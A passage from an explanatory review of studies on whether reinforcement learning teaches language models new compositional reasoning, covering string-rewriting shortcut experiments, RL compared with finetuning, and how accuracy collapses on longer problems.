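Zhang and colleagues argue that both sides are right about different problems. In their view, pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming so well that RL can add little except reliability, while artificial tasks leave more room for RL to teach new combinations of skills. Their experiment fits this account, but it used a very small model and one type of problem. It doesn't show where the boundary between the two kinds of problems lies for a large model whose pretraining data nobody has fully examined.

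The choice of RL problems matters as well. In standard RL, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems are the ones that would extend its abilities. If so, Yue and the others may have found a limit of standard RL rather than of RL in general. A curriculum that gradually raises the difficulty could get past it.

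Training length may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short RL training mainly brings out existing abilities, while longer training can modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve.

### How RL can turn steps into shortcuts

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that Yuan and colleagues started their experiment with a large pretrained model, which may already have been able to combine functions. To avoid this problem, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial system of rules for rewriting strings.

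Each rule lets the model replace a group of letters with a single letter, or the reverse. During pretraining, the model saw long, aimless chains of such steps. During RL, it had to reduce a string to one particular letter, and it received a reward only if the final letter was correct. It could write at most 256 tokens, which is enough for the ordinary step-by-step solution at difficulty 1. Each higher level adds one step, so the ordinary solution no longer fits.

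RL training used problems from levels 1 to 3, and the test included problems up to level 5. Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems at levels 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

The model did this by developing shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "a" after two steps, and the model learned to make that change in one. It also learned to apply two unrelated rules at once. Early in training it mostly used single rules, and combined steps became more common than single rules only after about 12,500 rounds.

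The reward didn't require valid steps, so a model could earn it by guessing. There were only 20 letters, so a model that wrote a random one at the end would be right at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time. But the researchers found that invalid rewriting steps stayed rare under RL, so guessing is unlikely to be the main explanation.

RL worked better than finetuning the model on its own correct solutions. Finetuning led to faster progress at first but then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods treat faulty steps. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the four successes and three of the four failures. Finetuning on the successes teaches the model to copy the shortcut. GRPO, the RL method, also uses the failures, and makes the shortcut less likely because it is more common among them.

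The model developed shortcuts readily only when its pretraining text often contained several reducing steps in a row. In a control experiment, reducing steps were just as common overall but appeared less often in sequence, and the model did not develop the shortcuts in the same way. Seeing the individual steps many times was therefore not enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites other work that similarly concludes that covering the relevant parts in training doesn't always enable a model to combine them.

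Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. They first used SFT to teach the model to remove one element at a time. At the four levels that didn't fit within the length limit, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level, with 16 attempts per problem. Before RL, the model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts.

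Some of the shortcuts worked beyond the cases in training. For example, "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" is always the same as X, because exactly one of two identical things can never be true. The model had neither needed this shortcut nor seen it demonstrated in training, but used it correctly in 7 of the 9 circuits that tested it.

These procedures are new, but the original model failed the harder problems at least partly because it reached its length limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of them one step at a time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that RL can compress familiar steps than that it can make a model reason to greater depth.

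### Where composition breaks down

Before the current methods were developed, researchers already doubted how far models could combine steps. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and others found that transformers' performance fell quickly as multiplication problems and logic puzzles grew more complex. They argued that the models were matching pieces of solutions from their training data without learning a general procedure.

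*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* revisited the question in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. These models did extremely well on existing tests of reasoning about networks of connected points, but those tests were fairly simple. On larger generated problems, the models' accuracy dropped abruptly. The paper also compared the problems with real networks and collections of proofs. Most real examples were within the models' range, but the most complex were well beyond it.

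If every step is equally reliable and errors are independent, accuracy falls gradually, and a problem has to become about 22 times longer for accuracy to drop from 90% to 10%. If accuracy collapses over a much shorter range, either the steps must be getting less reliable or the model must be running out of space. Liang and colleagues saw steps become less reliable in their model trained on single steps, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 22% when the problems became three times longer.

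The models in the 2025 paper are more than a year old, so the point at which they failed is a poor guide to the limits of current ones. Small improvements in the reliability of each step can move that point a long way. If steps fail independently, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about half of all 14-step problems. At 98% it solves about half of 34-step problems, and at 99.9% about half of problems with almost 700 steps. To find the current limit, researchers would have to run newer models on the same kind of generated problems and increase the length until accuracy falls.
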